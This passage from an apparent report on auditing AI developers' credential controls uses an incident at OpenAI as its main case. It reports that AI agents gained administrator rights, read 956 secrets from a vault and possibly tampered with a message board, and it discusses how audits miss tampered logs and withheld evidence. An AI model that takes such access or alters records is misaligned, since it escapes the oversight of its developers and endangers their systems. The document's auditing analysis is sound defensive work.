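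These terms left out most of what a credential auditor would want to know. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and everything after 13 July, including the day agents read 956 secrets from a vault. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator rights over the package store that day, but confirming this was also out of scope. If agents had created an administrator account in May, the review would probably not have found it.

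The team couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff supplied it. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and its reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which tends to miss behavior nobody has thought of yet. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by whether the agent had used the agents' main message board. The team expanded and revised their report considerably as the data improved.

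Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything, and Wijk and colleagues praise its openness. But the first selection mattered because an engineer who searched in good faith for "credentials involved in the incident" would leave out the ones nobody suspected.

The team also tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A credential auditor could similarly draw 100 random logins to a model server and check whether each credential was on the developer's list. If every credential were listed, the auditor could be 95% confident that unlisted credentials accounted for less than about 3% of logins. But an intruder's key might account for only ten logins in a million, and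 a sample of 100 would probably miss it.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, which would have been a worse problem for a credential audit. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within its time and computing limits, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times. Estimates are good enough to describe how an attack unfolded, but they may not show whether a manager approved a token before or after an engineer created it.

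OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The team saw no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting messages, but couldn't rule it out. An auditor who receives a copy of a log should therefore ask when the copy was made and who could have edited the original before then.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that these agents made mistakes the team didn't catch for some time, and they expect that others remain. Sol was also among the models whose agents had used the message board, so a model under investigation was helping to read the evidence.

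A credential auditor can avoid most of this problem by using an ordinary program to compare identifiers and times. The program gives the same answer on every run, and another expert can check its code. AI is more useful for free text, such as the reasons engineers give in tickets, and a person can then reread a random sample to estimate how often the AI was wrong.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's code

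METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test deeper access. According to CNA, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they said the pilot wasn't meant to provide full public transparency.

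With this kind of access, a credential auditor could judge the design of a control, for example by reading the code to see whether an administrator can approve her own request. To find out whether the control worked in March, the auditor would also need March's logs and tickets. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

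OpenAI later told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether it fixed any weaknesses that affected only research systems.

### The November agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and a blogger, thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the terms:

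| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
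| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these tasks, as described, covers credentials or access control. The evaluators may see source code and monitoring systems, so one of them could come across a badly protected key, but nobody is assigned to list the keys or check who approved them. OpenAI and METR are also discussing a broader review of monitoring. They haven't settled its scope, so they could add the credentials that control the monitoring system. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a credential audit does.

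The evaluators' access to people is limited too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo's terms, evaluators contacted by an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

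Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A credential auditor has a particular reason to want some of them, because an engineer who creates a key during an outage may well message a colleague about it and never file a ticket. It would be reasonable to search the on-call team's channels around each outage, but excessive to read every employee's messages.

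In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. A developer has good reason to screen people before giving them access to its systems, but with an unlimited veto it could also reject whoever is best at finding forgotten keys. It would be fairer to let the developer reject someone only on security grounds and require it to give the reason in writing.

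Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction would hardly limit a credential auditor who could search the logs. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team made an unrecorded key in March. The auditor would want to find the key in the vault's log anyway, since an interview isn't sufficient evidence. An auditor who couldn't search the log might know about the key but be unable to report it.

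### Who decides what gets published

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

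Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

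OpenAI's terms varied over the summer. In June, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, but Wijk and colleagues could state whether anything important was missing. In the monitoring pilot, the researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions, so a reader who sees no mention of them in the pilot's summary can't tell whether there were any.

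More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Even with those terms, an evaluator may soften a report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

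Reuters reports that the labs also discussed having their employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. An observer does little harm while an auditor compares two lists of credentials. But an engineer who is asked whether managers read requests before approving them is likely to be more guarded if someone from head office is in the room. Observers should therefore stay out of interviews, and they shouldn't know about planted tokens in advance.

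Staff may be cautious even when no observer is present. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face review. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

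OpenAI gives a different account in its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

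Either way, the dismissals could make an auditor's interviews less useful. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). An on-call engineer with those fears might not volunteer that her team skips tickets at weekends. Before the interviews, the developer should tell staff in writing what they may discuss with the auditor and promise not to punish them for discussing it. A clear list would also help the developer, because employees would know what they must not share.

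### The risk of letting an auditor in

Developers have security reasons to restrict auditors' access, since each auditor's account is one more credential that a thief can steal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British security think tank RUSI, rate the risks of different kinds of access. A high rating means that the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. Two of their risk categories apply directly to auditors' accounts: credential compromise, in which someone steals the evaluator's login, and access persistence, in which the login still works after the evaluator's access should have ended.

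| What the evaluator can use | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|
| A model, by asking it questions | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | Not rated |
| A model's internals, with permission to change them | Medium | High |
| The computing infrastructure | High | High |

These ratings are indicative and come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. The matrix is for people who evaluate models and has no row for logs, tickets or lists of credentials, which are most of what a credential auditor needs. An account on the vault or the identity provider is closest to the infrastructure row, which has two high ratings.

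Giving the auditor an exported list of credentials is safer but still carries some risk. Although the list contains no secrets, a thief could use it to find the oldest signing key and the administrator account nobody has used for a year.

Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 theft of tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, which they searched for more credentials, including AWS access keys. An auditing firm with accounts at several AI developers would be a similarly attractive target, because its credentials could give a thief access to several companies' systems.

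Credential records can also reveal trade secrets. A competitor who learned that an issuer created 8.7 million hourly tokens in six months could work out that about 2,000 jobs were running at a time. A ticket to "rotate the training token" may include an unreleased model's code name. But the auditor doesn't need the weights, the training data or the methods, so developers have less to fear from a credential audit than from many model evaluations.

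The argument for giving auditors access is that a developer that selects the evidence can control what the audit finds. Suppose a developer has 20 systems, and three of them contain all its unauthorized changes. An auditor who picks five systems at random has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the three. If the developer picks the five, it can leave out all three, and a reader couldn't tell the resulting clean audit from an honest one.

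### What each restriction costs

The table shows which tests each restriction weakens and what the auditor can still conclude if the other conditions are good.

| Restriction | Tests it weakens | What the auditor can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has no right to run queries | Whether the lists are complete, and whether every logged change has an approval | Whether the changes in the supplied records had approval |
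| The developer chooses the systems | Any estimate for the whole company | How the procedure worked in those systems |
| The developer chooses the interviewees | Whether approvers read requests, and what staff do in an outage | What those employees described, where other records support it |
| Visits are short | Tracing causes, surprise snapshots, and revocations that take weeks | Whether the design is sound, and whether logged changes match approvals |
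| Research systems are excluded | The search for keys to unreleased models | How credentials changed in production |
| The auditor can't retest fixes | Whether the developer closed a gap or withdrew an old secret | That the fault existed on the day of the test |
| The developer redacts the report | The reader's ability to check the reasoning | Everything the auditor concluded, though readers may see only part of it |

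These restrictions make it harder for an auditor to support the developer's claim, but under any of them the auditor can still disprove it by finding a single unapproved token. A clean result from a restricted audit is therefore weak evidence, so a developer that expects a good result has a reason to offer more access.

Losing the right to run queries does the most damage, because the auditor then can't tell what the developer left out. If a developer will agree to only one request, the auditor should ask for this right. The right to choose the systems is the next most important. If the developer insists on choosing first, the auditor can ask to add two systems at random, without notice. That gives the developer a reason to keep all 20 in order, though two systems are still weak evidence about the rest.

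The usual problem with interviewees is that the developer offers the people who know the procedure best. These are often managers, who may never have had to restore a service at 3 a.m. It is better for the auditor to choose interviewees from the logs, such as the engineers who created the most credentials outside office hours. If the developer offers a substitute, the auditor should ask why.

How much a short visit limits an audit depends on how much of the work a program can do. A program can match 2,000 changes to approvals in seconds. But if three auditors also have to explain 15 discrepancies at two hours each and discuss 60 approvals with managers at 20 minutes each, they need 50 hours. Two eight-hour days give them 48, with no time to check whether the lists were complete. A two-day visit also can't show whether a developer finishes a month-long changeover like OpenAI's replacement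 of its macOS certificates. Several short visits, some at short notice, are more useful than one long one.

Short visits weaken an audit especially when the developer also selects the data. If the review at OpenAI had ended after the planned two days, the team would have had to report on the smaller set of transcripts.

An auditor who can't enter the research systems can still test whether they are separate from production by checking the production side for signing keys shared with research and for logins from research machines. Even if the auditor finds neither, they have no evidence about the keys to an unreleased model, so they should state with each conclusion in the report that the audit covered only production credentials.

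Refusing a retest is hard to justify, since trying an old secret takes minutes. Without a retest, the auditor should report the fix as the developer's claim, not as an audit finding. Some fixes also introduce new faults or leave part of the problem in place. For example, an administrator might block one way of creating unapproved tokens but leave the recovery tool open.

Redaction is the easiest restriction to accept, provided that the two sides agree on limits before testing starts. The developer should be able to remove the names of systems and suppliers, but not the number of credentials tested, the number of deviations, or whether any deviation involved a signing key or an administrator account. The auditor should have the right to say where the developer removed something and whether the removal affected the conclusion. Apollo has similar terms with OpenAI, which can ask it to remove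 confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### Safer ways to give access

A read-only account lets an auditor search the records without changing them, but someone who can read everything in a vault can also read the secrets, as OpenAI's agents did. The account should show each secret's name, version, owner and dates, but never the secret itself. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, hardware security keys for logging in, and checks for dormant evaluation accounts. An account that works only from a machine on the premises would be safer still.

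The auditor's account should go through the same procedure as everyone else's, so its request, approval and revocation should appear on the list of changes. The auditor should try to log in the day after the account expires. A successful login would show that the developer had failed to revoke access, but a failed login is only weak evidence that other accounts are revoked properly, because the developer's staff probably took special care with this one.

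The developer will reasonably want to log what the auditor does. But if the auditor searches for one engineer's name and that engineer's team can read the log, she will know she is under suspicion. The session logs should therefore go to the developer's internal auditors. The auditor can also download every administrator's changes and do the narrower search in that copy.

**Queries that the auditor writes and the developer runs.** The auditor doesn't need an account. An engineer checks that the auditor's query won't expose secrets or slow down a live system, then runs it while the auditor watches. The developer may hide columns but not rows. For example, it can replace a model's code name with "Model 7" throughout, so that the auditor can still follow the model from ticket to log, but it can't leave out Model 7's records.

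In the review at OpenAI, the team worked directly with about 1.2 million message-board entries out of roughly 20 million entries in the same storage area. They didn't just accept OpenAI's word that the remaining 18.8 million were irrelevant. They examined them with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they didn't look like deliberate messages.

As with snapshots, the developer shouldn't know the query in advance, so the auditor should bring it on the day. Choosing the engineer at random from those with the right permissions also helps. Neither precaution helps if someone has already altered the records, so the auditor still needs planted tokens and comparisons with outside sources. I expect most developers to find this arrangement the easiest to agree to, because nobody outside the company receives a login.

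A **clean room** is a supervised office where auditors can read the full records but can't take anything out until the developer has checked it for confidential information. The monitoring pilot had some of these features. A clean room suits material that would be dangerous to export, such as a full list of administrator accounts.

The developer owns the computers in the room, so it could read the auditor's notes or interfere with the auditor's software. The auditor should bring a program whose hash they have recorded, and run it first on made-up data with known faults. That would catch a broken or replaced program, but not a machine that runs the program correctly only during the test. For the most important results, the auditor can repeat some of the matches by hand.

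An auditor who leaves the evidence behind may be unable to show what the records contained if someone challenges the audit two years later. One solution is to encrypt a copy of the evidence at the end of the visit. The developer stores the copy, a third party holds the decryption key, and the auditor keeps a hash of the copy. The developer could still lose or destroy the copy but couldn't alter it undetected.

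**Split teams.** An auditing firm can divide its staff into a small inner team that sees the sensitive records and an outer team that designs the tests and writes the report from the results. The inner team's members could agree not to work at a rival developer for a year. This would address much of the concern about secrets reaching competitors without barring the whole firm from working with other developers.

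The outer team has to trust colleagues whose evidence it can't see, and those colleagues may leave out relevant details. An inner team asked only for the number of unapproved tokens might correctly answer "three" without mentioning that all three came from the same engineer. Someone senior should therefore be able to look at any record behind a result. Splitting teams is also hard for a small organisation. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, and would soon run out of specialists if each inner team were banned for a year.

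An auditor could combine these methods at the invented developer with 1,892 safety-relevant credentials, without requiring it to hand over any secrets or a standing administrator login. The auditor would bring the queries, and the developer's engineers would run them across every system in scope. An inner team would examine the discrepancies in a clean room, and the report would contain counts instead of names. The auditor would return a month later to retest the fixes.

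Whatever the arrangement, the auditor should keep a dated record of each request that the developer refused, delayed or met only in part, along with the developer's reason. A developer can reasonably refuse to export the administrator list because it would help a thief, if it offers to show the auditor the list in a clean room instead. If the developer offers no other way to see the list, the auditor can't test the administrator accounts, even if the reason for refusing is good.

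## Writing the opinion and judging how far to rely on it

An auditor who never saw the administrator accounts can still write a long and accurate report. Most readers will turn straight to the conclusion, so the auditor has to disclose the omission there and not in an appendix. Financial auditors have standard wordings for such omissions, which suit credential audits fairly well.

### Forms of opinion

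Auditors offer two degrees of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not certain, they test enough to state a view directly, such as "in our opinion, the developer followed its procedure". For limited assurance, they do less, mainly asking questions and reading documents, and they state the conclusion in the negative, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the developer broke its procedure. People easily mistake this for stronger assurance than it is, because an auditor who checks little can miss violations.

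The auditor then chooses one of four kinds of opinion. The names are confusing at first, since an unqualified opinion is the good result and a qualified one contains a reservation.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no serious fault | Every change had a genuine approval, and the lists were complete |
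| Qualified | There is a serious fault or gap, but only in one area | The auditor couldn't test one research cluster |
| Adverse | The evidence shows serious faults throughout | Administrators could create keys without approval, and many did |
| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the auditor can't form a view | The developer refused to show its administrator accounts |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two financial auditing standards in support. But under those standards, a refusal leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, because an adverse opinion requires evidence of a fault and the auditor has none. If the auditor explains the reason for a disclaimer, readers can draw their own inference. In a credential audit, a single refusal may be enough to require a disclaimer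 if it covers the identity provider's administrators.

Because the developer's claim says "only", one unapproved signing key makes it false. An auditor who gives an opinion on the claim then has to give an adverse one, even if the other 1,999 changes were in order. A developer with one lapse would get the same opinion as a developer with no controls. It is fairer to give two opinions, one on the claim and one on whether the controls worked. The developer can also amend its claim before the auditor signs, for example to "only through our procedure, except for the nine credentials listed here". The auditor can then give an unqualified opinion on the amended claim, as long as the developer always publishes the exceptions with it.

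Before testing begins, the auditor and developer should agree on which deviations count as serious. An unapproved administrator account or signing key should always count, however briefly it existed. A ticket filed a day late for a token that can only read usage statistics probably shouldn't. If they wait until they have the results, the developer will have a reason to argue that each deviation was minor.

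### Three sample conclusions

The weakest useful conclusion covers only the design of the procedure, on one date:

> Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer's credential procedure was unsuitably designed on 30 June. We did not test whether staff followed it.

To write this, the auditor needs the written procedure, a walkthrough of one change and some interviews. A few days may be enough. A stronger conclusion covers what staff did over six months:

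> In our opinion, all 2,000 changes to safety-relevant credentials that the developer recorded between 1 January and 30 June had the approval that its procedure requires. We did not test whether the developer recorded every change.

For this the auditor has to match every recorded change to an approval, check who had authority on each day, read the reviews of emergency access, and interview enough approvers to judge whether they read the requests. The invented developer could honestly receive this opinion even though nine of its credentials had no recorded creation. It couldn't receive the next one without listing them as exceptions, so suppose that it fixes those faults and the auditor returns for the second half of the year:

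> In our opinion, between 1 July and 31 December the developer created, rotated and revoked safety-relevant credentials in its production and research systems only through its approved procedure. The credentials it revoked no longer worked. We could not have detected a credential that left no trace in the systems we examined or in outside records.

The auditor now needs evidence on all five parts of the claim: complete opening and closing lists with every difference explained, surprise snapshots in between, logs that an outsider could check for alteration, records from suppliers, and tests of old secrets. The auditor also needs the right to run queries on every system in scope. Some of this work has to start before the period does, because the auditor cannot collect July's hourly log roots in December. A developer that wants the third conclusion therefore has to hire its auditor at least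 six months before it can receive that conclusion.

Developers may ask the auditor to drop the last sentence because it makes a good result look less impressive. It should stay, since without it many readers would take the opinion as a guarantee that no rogue key exists.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

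| Level | Access | Duration | Cost | Ready | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to the model, and a little internal information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Now | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, internal documents, staff in several teams | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Faults in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
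| AAL-3, high | All models, detailed logs, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

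The dates for the upper two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. In January the paper called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

These levels describe audits of a whole developer, so an audit of credentials alone doesn't fit the scale exactly. The evidence for the first sample conclusion places it at AAL-1. The second is closer to AAL-2, where auditors rely mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. The third goes beyond AAL-2 in one respect, because a program checks every change in every system instead of a sample. It falls short of AAL-3, where auditors have several years and the authority to examine any decision or process in the company.

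Logs are where a credential audit can get furthest ahead. The paper asks for logs with cryptographic provenance at AAL-3, and for tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure only at AAL-4. Covering everything is hard because a developer's training systems produce enormous amounts of data from thousands of machines. Credentials come from far fewer systems. A developer could start with these steps now:

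1. Switch on integrity validation for the cloud accounts' administrative logs.
2. Copy every credential change, approval and edit to the issuing rules into one Merkle-tree log.
3. Send the log's root each hour to the auditor and to one other outsider.
4. Move signing keys into HSMs that can attest to them.

None of this needs new research, and Certificate Transparency already works on a far larger scale.

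Those four steps wouldn't raise the audit to AAL-4, where several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts, inspectors arrive unannounced, and hired attackers try to defeat the verification tools themselves. They also can't reveal a token that the vault never logged. An accurate description would be "AAL-2, with tamper-evident logs of credential changes since July".

A high level of assurance on a narrow subject can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. For example, a reader makes this error by concluding that the model weights are safe because an audit of production credentials was clean.

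### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it

Independence rules also get stricter at higher assurance levels. At AAL-2, the auditor must have income from several sources, publish its terms of engagement, and observe a waiting period before staff move between the audit firm and the developer. At AAL-3, the developer is not allowed to pay the auditor.

Current practice falls well short of that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how, without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest. A developer doesn't have to threaten evaluators to influence them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access.

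On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is in charge of the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) lists tests of models and their safeguards as the tasks. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, which could include commitments about who can access the model weights.

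Anthropic and Accenture were already close. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture would have the same conflict of interest if it ever audited OpenAI.

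On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter about embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, no payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them". On a plain reading, Accenture doesn't meet the last condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes the same conflict.

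Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and agrees that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, since evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how Accenture will keep Faculty's judgement separate from its Claude business. Although nothing so far shows that Faculty will be lenient, a reader of a clean report couldn't tell whether it had been.

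Refusing payment does not fully secure an auditor's independence. Anthropic is also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

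A rough calculation shows how much independence is worth to a reader. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer made unapproved credential changes last year, and that a developer with none always gets a clean report. If a thorough audit misses such changes 10% of the time, a clean report should lower her estimate to:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

If the auditor is just as thorough but withholds half of what it finds, the bad changes go unreported 55% of the time, and a clean report lowers her estimate only from 20% to about 12%. A clean report from an honest auditor with a weak method would lower it even less. The random sample of 60 misses five bad changes 86% of the time, so her estimate would fall only to 18%. The 20%, the 10% and the half are invented, but the comparison suggests that a conflict of interest can remove most of the value of good testing.

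AI developers could pay into a fund that assigns each of them an auditor for a fixed term. Pooled funding has a long history in other industries. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

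Until such a fund exists, the board's audit committee, not the security team whose keys are being tested, should choose the auditor. The fee should be fixed in advance, and the report should list all other business between the two firms. If the developer dismisses an auditor, it should publish the reason, because otherwise it can keep changing firms until it finds a lenient one. An auditing firm also shouldn't test a vault or identity provider that its consultants installed.

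### Relying on the developer's internal audit

An external auditor can't be present every day, so it may want to use checks that the developer's internal auditors have already done. The PCAOB's standards for financial audits allow this if the external auditor first assesses the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and then tests some of their work. The more risk and judgement a question involves, the more of the work the external auditor has to do itself.

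Internal auditors' objectivity about credentials depends on whom they report to and what they can change. If they report to the head of security instead of the board, they are checking their own boss's administrators. They also shouldn't hold credentials that could alter the records. If the same firm does both the internal and the external audit, it will be relying on its own work.

Internal auditors can take the daily snapshots and match changes to approvals. The external auditor can rerun the same program on a few random dates and compare the results. The external auditor can also plant an unapproved test token to check whether the internal team finds it and whether the finding reaches the board. The external auditor should personally test signing keys, administrator accounts and anything that looks like concealment, since an internal auditor's job may depend on the people involved.

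### When clean reports were wrong

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and began revoking them, and its parent company later said that external security auditors had concluded at the time that all of them were revoked. But at least one, for google.com, was still valid, and someone used it in August to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The public found out only in late August, after an Iranian Gmail user reported a browser warning, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

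The regular audits failed mainly in scope, because they mostly checked whether DigiNotar had suitable policies and procedures. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT later found that a single administrator login could reach all of the servers that issued certificates, which a technical test should have exposed. The July review had the right scope but used the wrong method. It needed a complete list of the certificates the intruder had issued, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The reviewers could have reported that every fraudulent certificate they knew of was revoked, but they had no sound basis for saying that all fraudulent certificates were.

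Symantec let four partner companies check applicants and approve certificates on its behalf, and relied partly on annual audits by outside firms to supervise them. The problem became public in January 2017, after Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public Certificate Transparency logs and found certificates that nobody could have checked properly, some made out to an organisation called "test". Symantec traced them to its Korean partner, CrossCert, whose auditor had not reported them. Google later estimated that 30,000 or more certificates across the partners were in doubt. Symantec called that exaggerated and counted 127 as wrongly issued.

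Even the lower number shows that the audits failed badly, mostly because of their method. The partners paid their own auditors, as is normal in that business, but a conflict of interest isn't needed to explain the failure. One person using a search tool on the public record of certificates found what the annual audits had missed. An AI developer's auditor who samples tickets without searching the issuing systems' logs is making the same mistake.

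Koivula and Tlaie use Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an example of failed auditor independence. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees and, by their account, ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour, even without outright fraud. More access and better tests wouldn't have helped much at Enron, because Arthur Andersen had a reason not to use them.

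### When an opinion expires

An audit opinion on January to June covers only those months. Readers usually want to know about the controls today, and the opinion becomes weaker evidence of that with every untested change. The hypothetical developer makes about 11 changes a day. Three months after the audit period ends, it has made roughly 1,000 more changes, and after six months it has made enough rotations to replace about three-quarters of its secrets.

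Conclusions about a procedure's design should stay valid longer than conclusions about particular keys. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about access controls and logging fades more slowly than assurance about a model's behaviour, but faster than assurance about governance. It seems reasonable to rely on an opinion about credentials for six months after the audit period ends, which is also the interval between access audits in the EU's Code of Practice.

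Some events should end the opinion sooner. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For credentials, the list could look like this:

| Event | What happens to the opinion |
|---|---|
| Someone finds an unapproved administrator account or signing key from the audit period | The auditor withdraws it |
| Evidence emerges that someone altered the logs | The auditor withdraws it |
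| A thief takes a signing key after the period | The auditor suspends it until the developer has replaced the key and checked for forged tokens |
| Someone switches off enforced approval, or logging stops without explanation | The auditor suspends it until they have examined the changes made in the meantime |
| The developer adopts a new identity provider, vault or token issuer | It lapses for the credentials that the new system issues |
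| A new cluster or an acquired company gets access to the weights | It continues, with a notice that it doesn't cover the addition |

The first two events show that the opinion was wrong, or had no sound basis, when the auditor signed it. After any of the others, the opinion may still be correct about the past but is a poor guide to the present.

The contract should require the developer to tell the auditor about these events within a day or so, because a company may otherwise keep them quiet. DigiNotar kept its break-in from the public for almost six weeks. However, a developer has a reason to hide a theft if reporting it means losing its clean opinion. A much harsher penalty for silence would help. For example, a promptly reported theft might lead to a two-week suspension of the opinion, while an unreported one would lead to its withdrawal and a public explanation. If the auditor receives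 the log's root every hour, they will also notice when the roots stop arriving.

An auditor can't recall a PDF once it has been sent out, and a developer's sales staff may keep sending customers last year's report. Each opinion should therefore link to a page on the auditor's website that shows whether the opinion is current, suspended or withdrawn. Browsers have long been able to check the status of a website's security certificate in a similar way.

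### What to publish

A full credential audit would be very useful to an intruder. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version. The public version can still be informative, because an attacker gains much more from locations than from totals. For example, reporting that three of 1,892 credentials lacked approval, and that one was an administrator account, would give an attacker almost nothing to use as long as the report left out the account's name, which might be all he needs.

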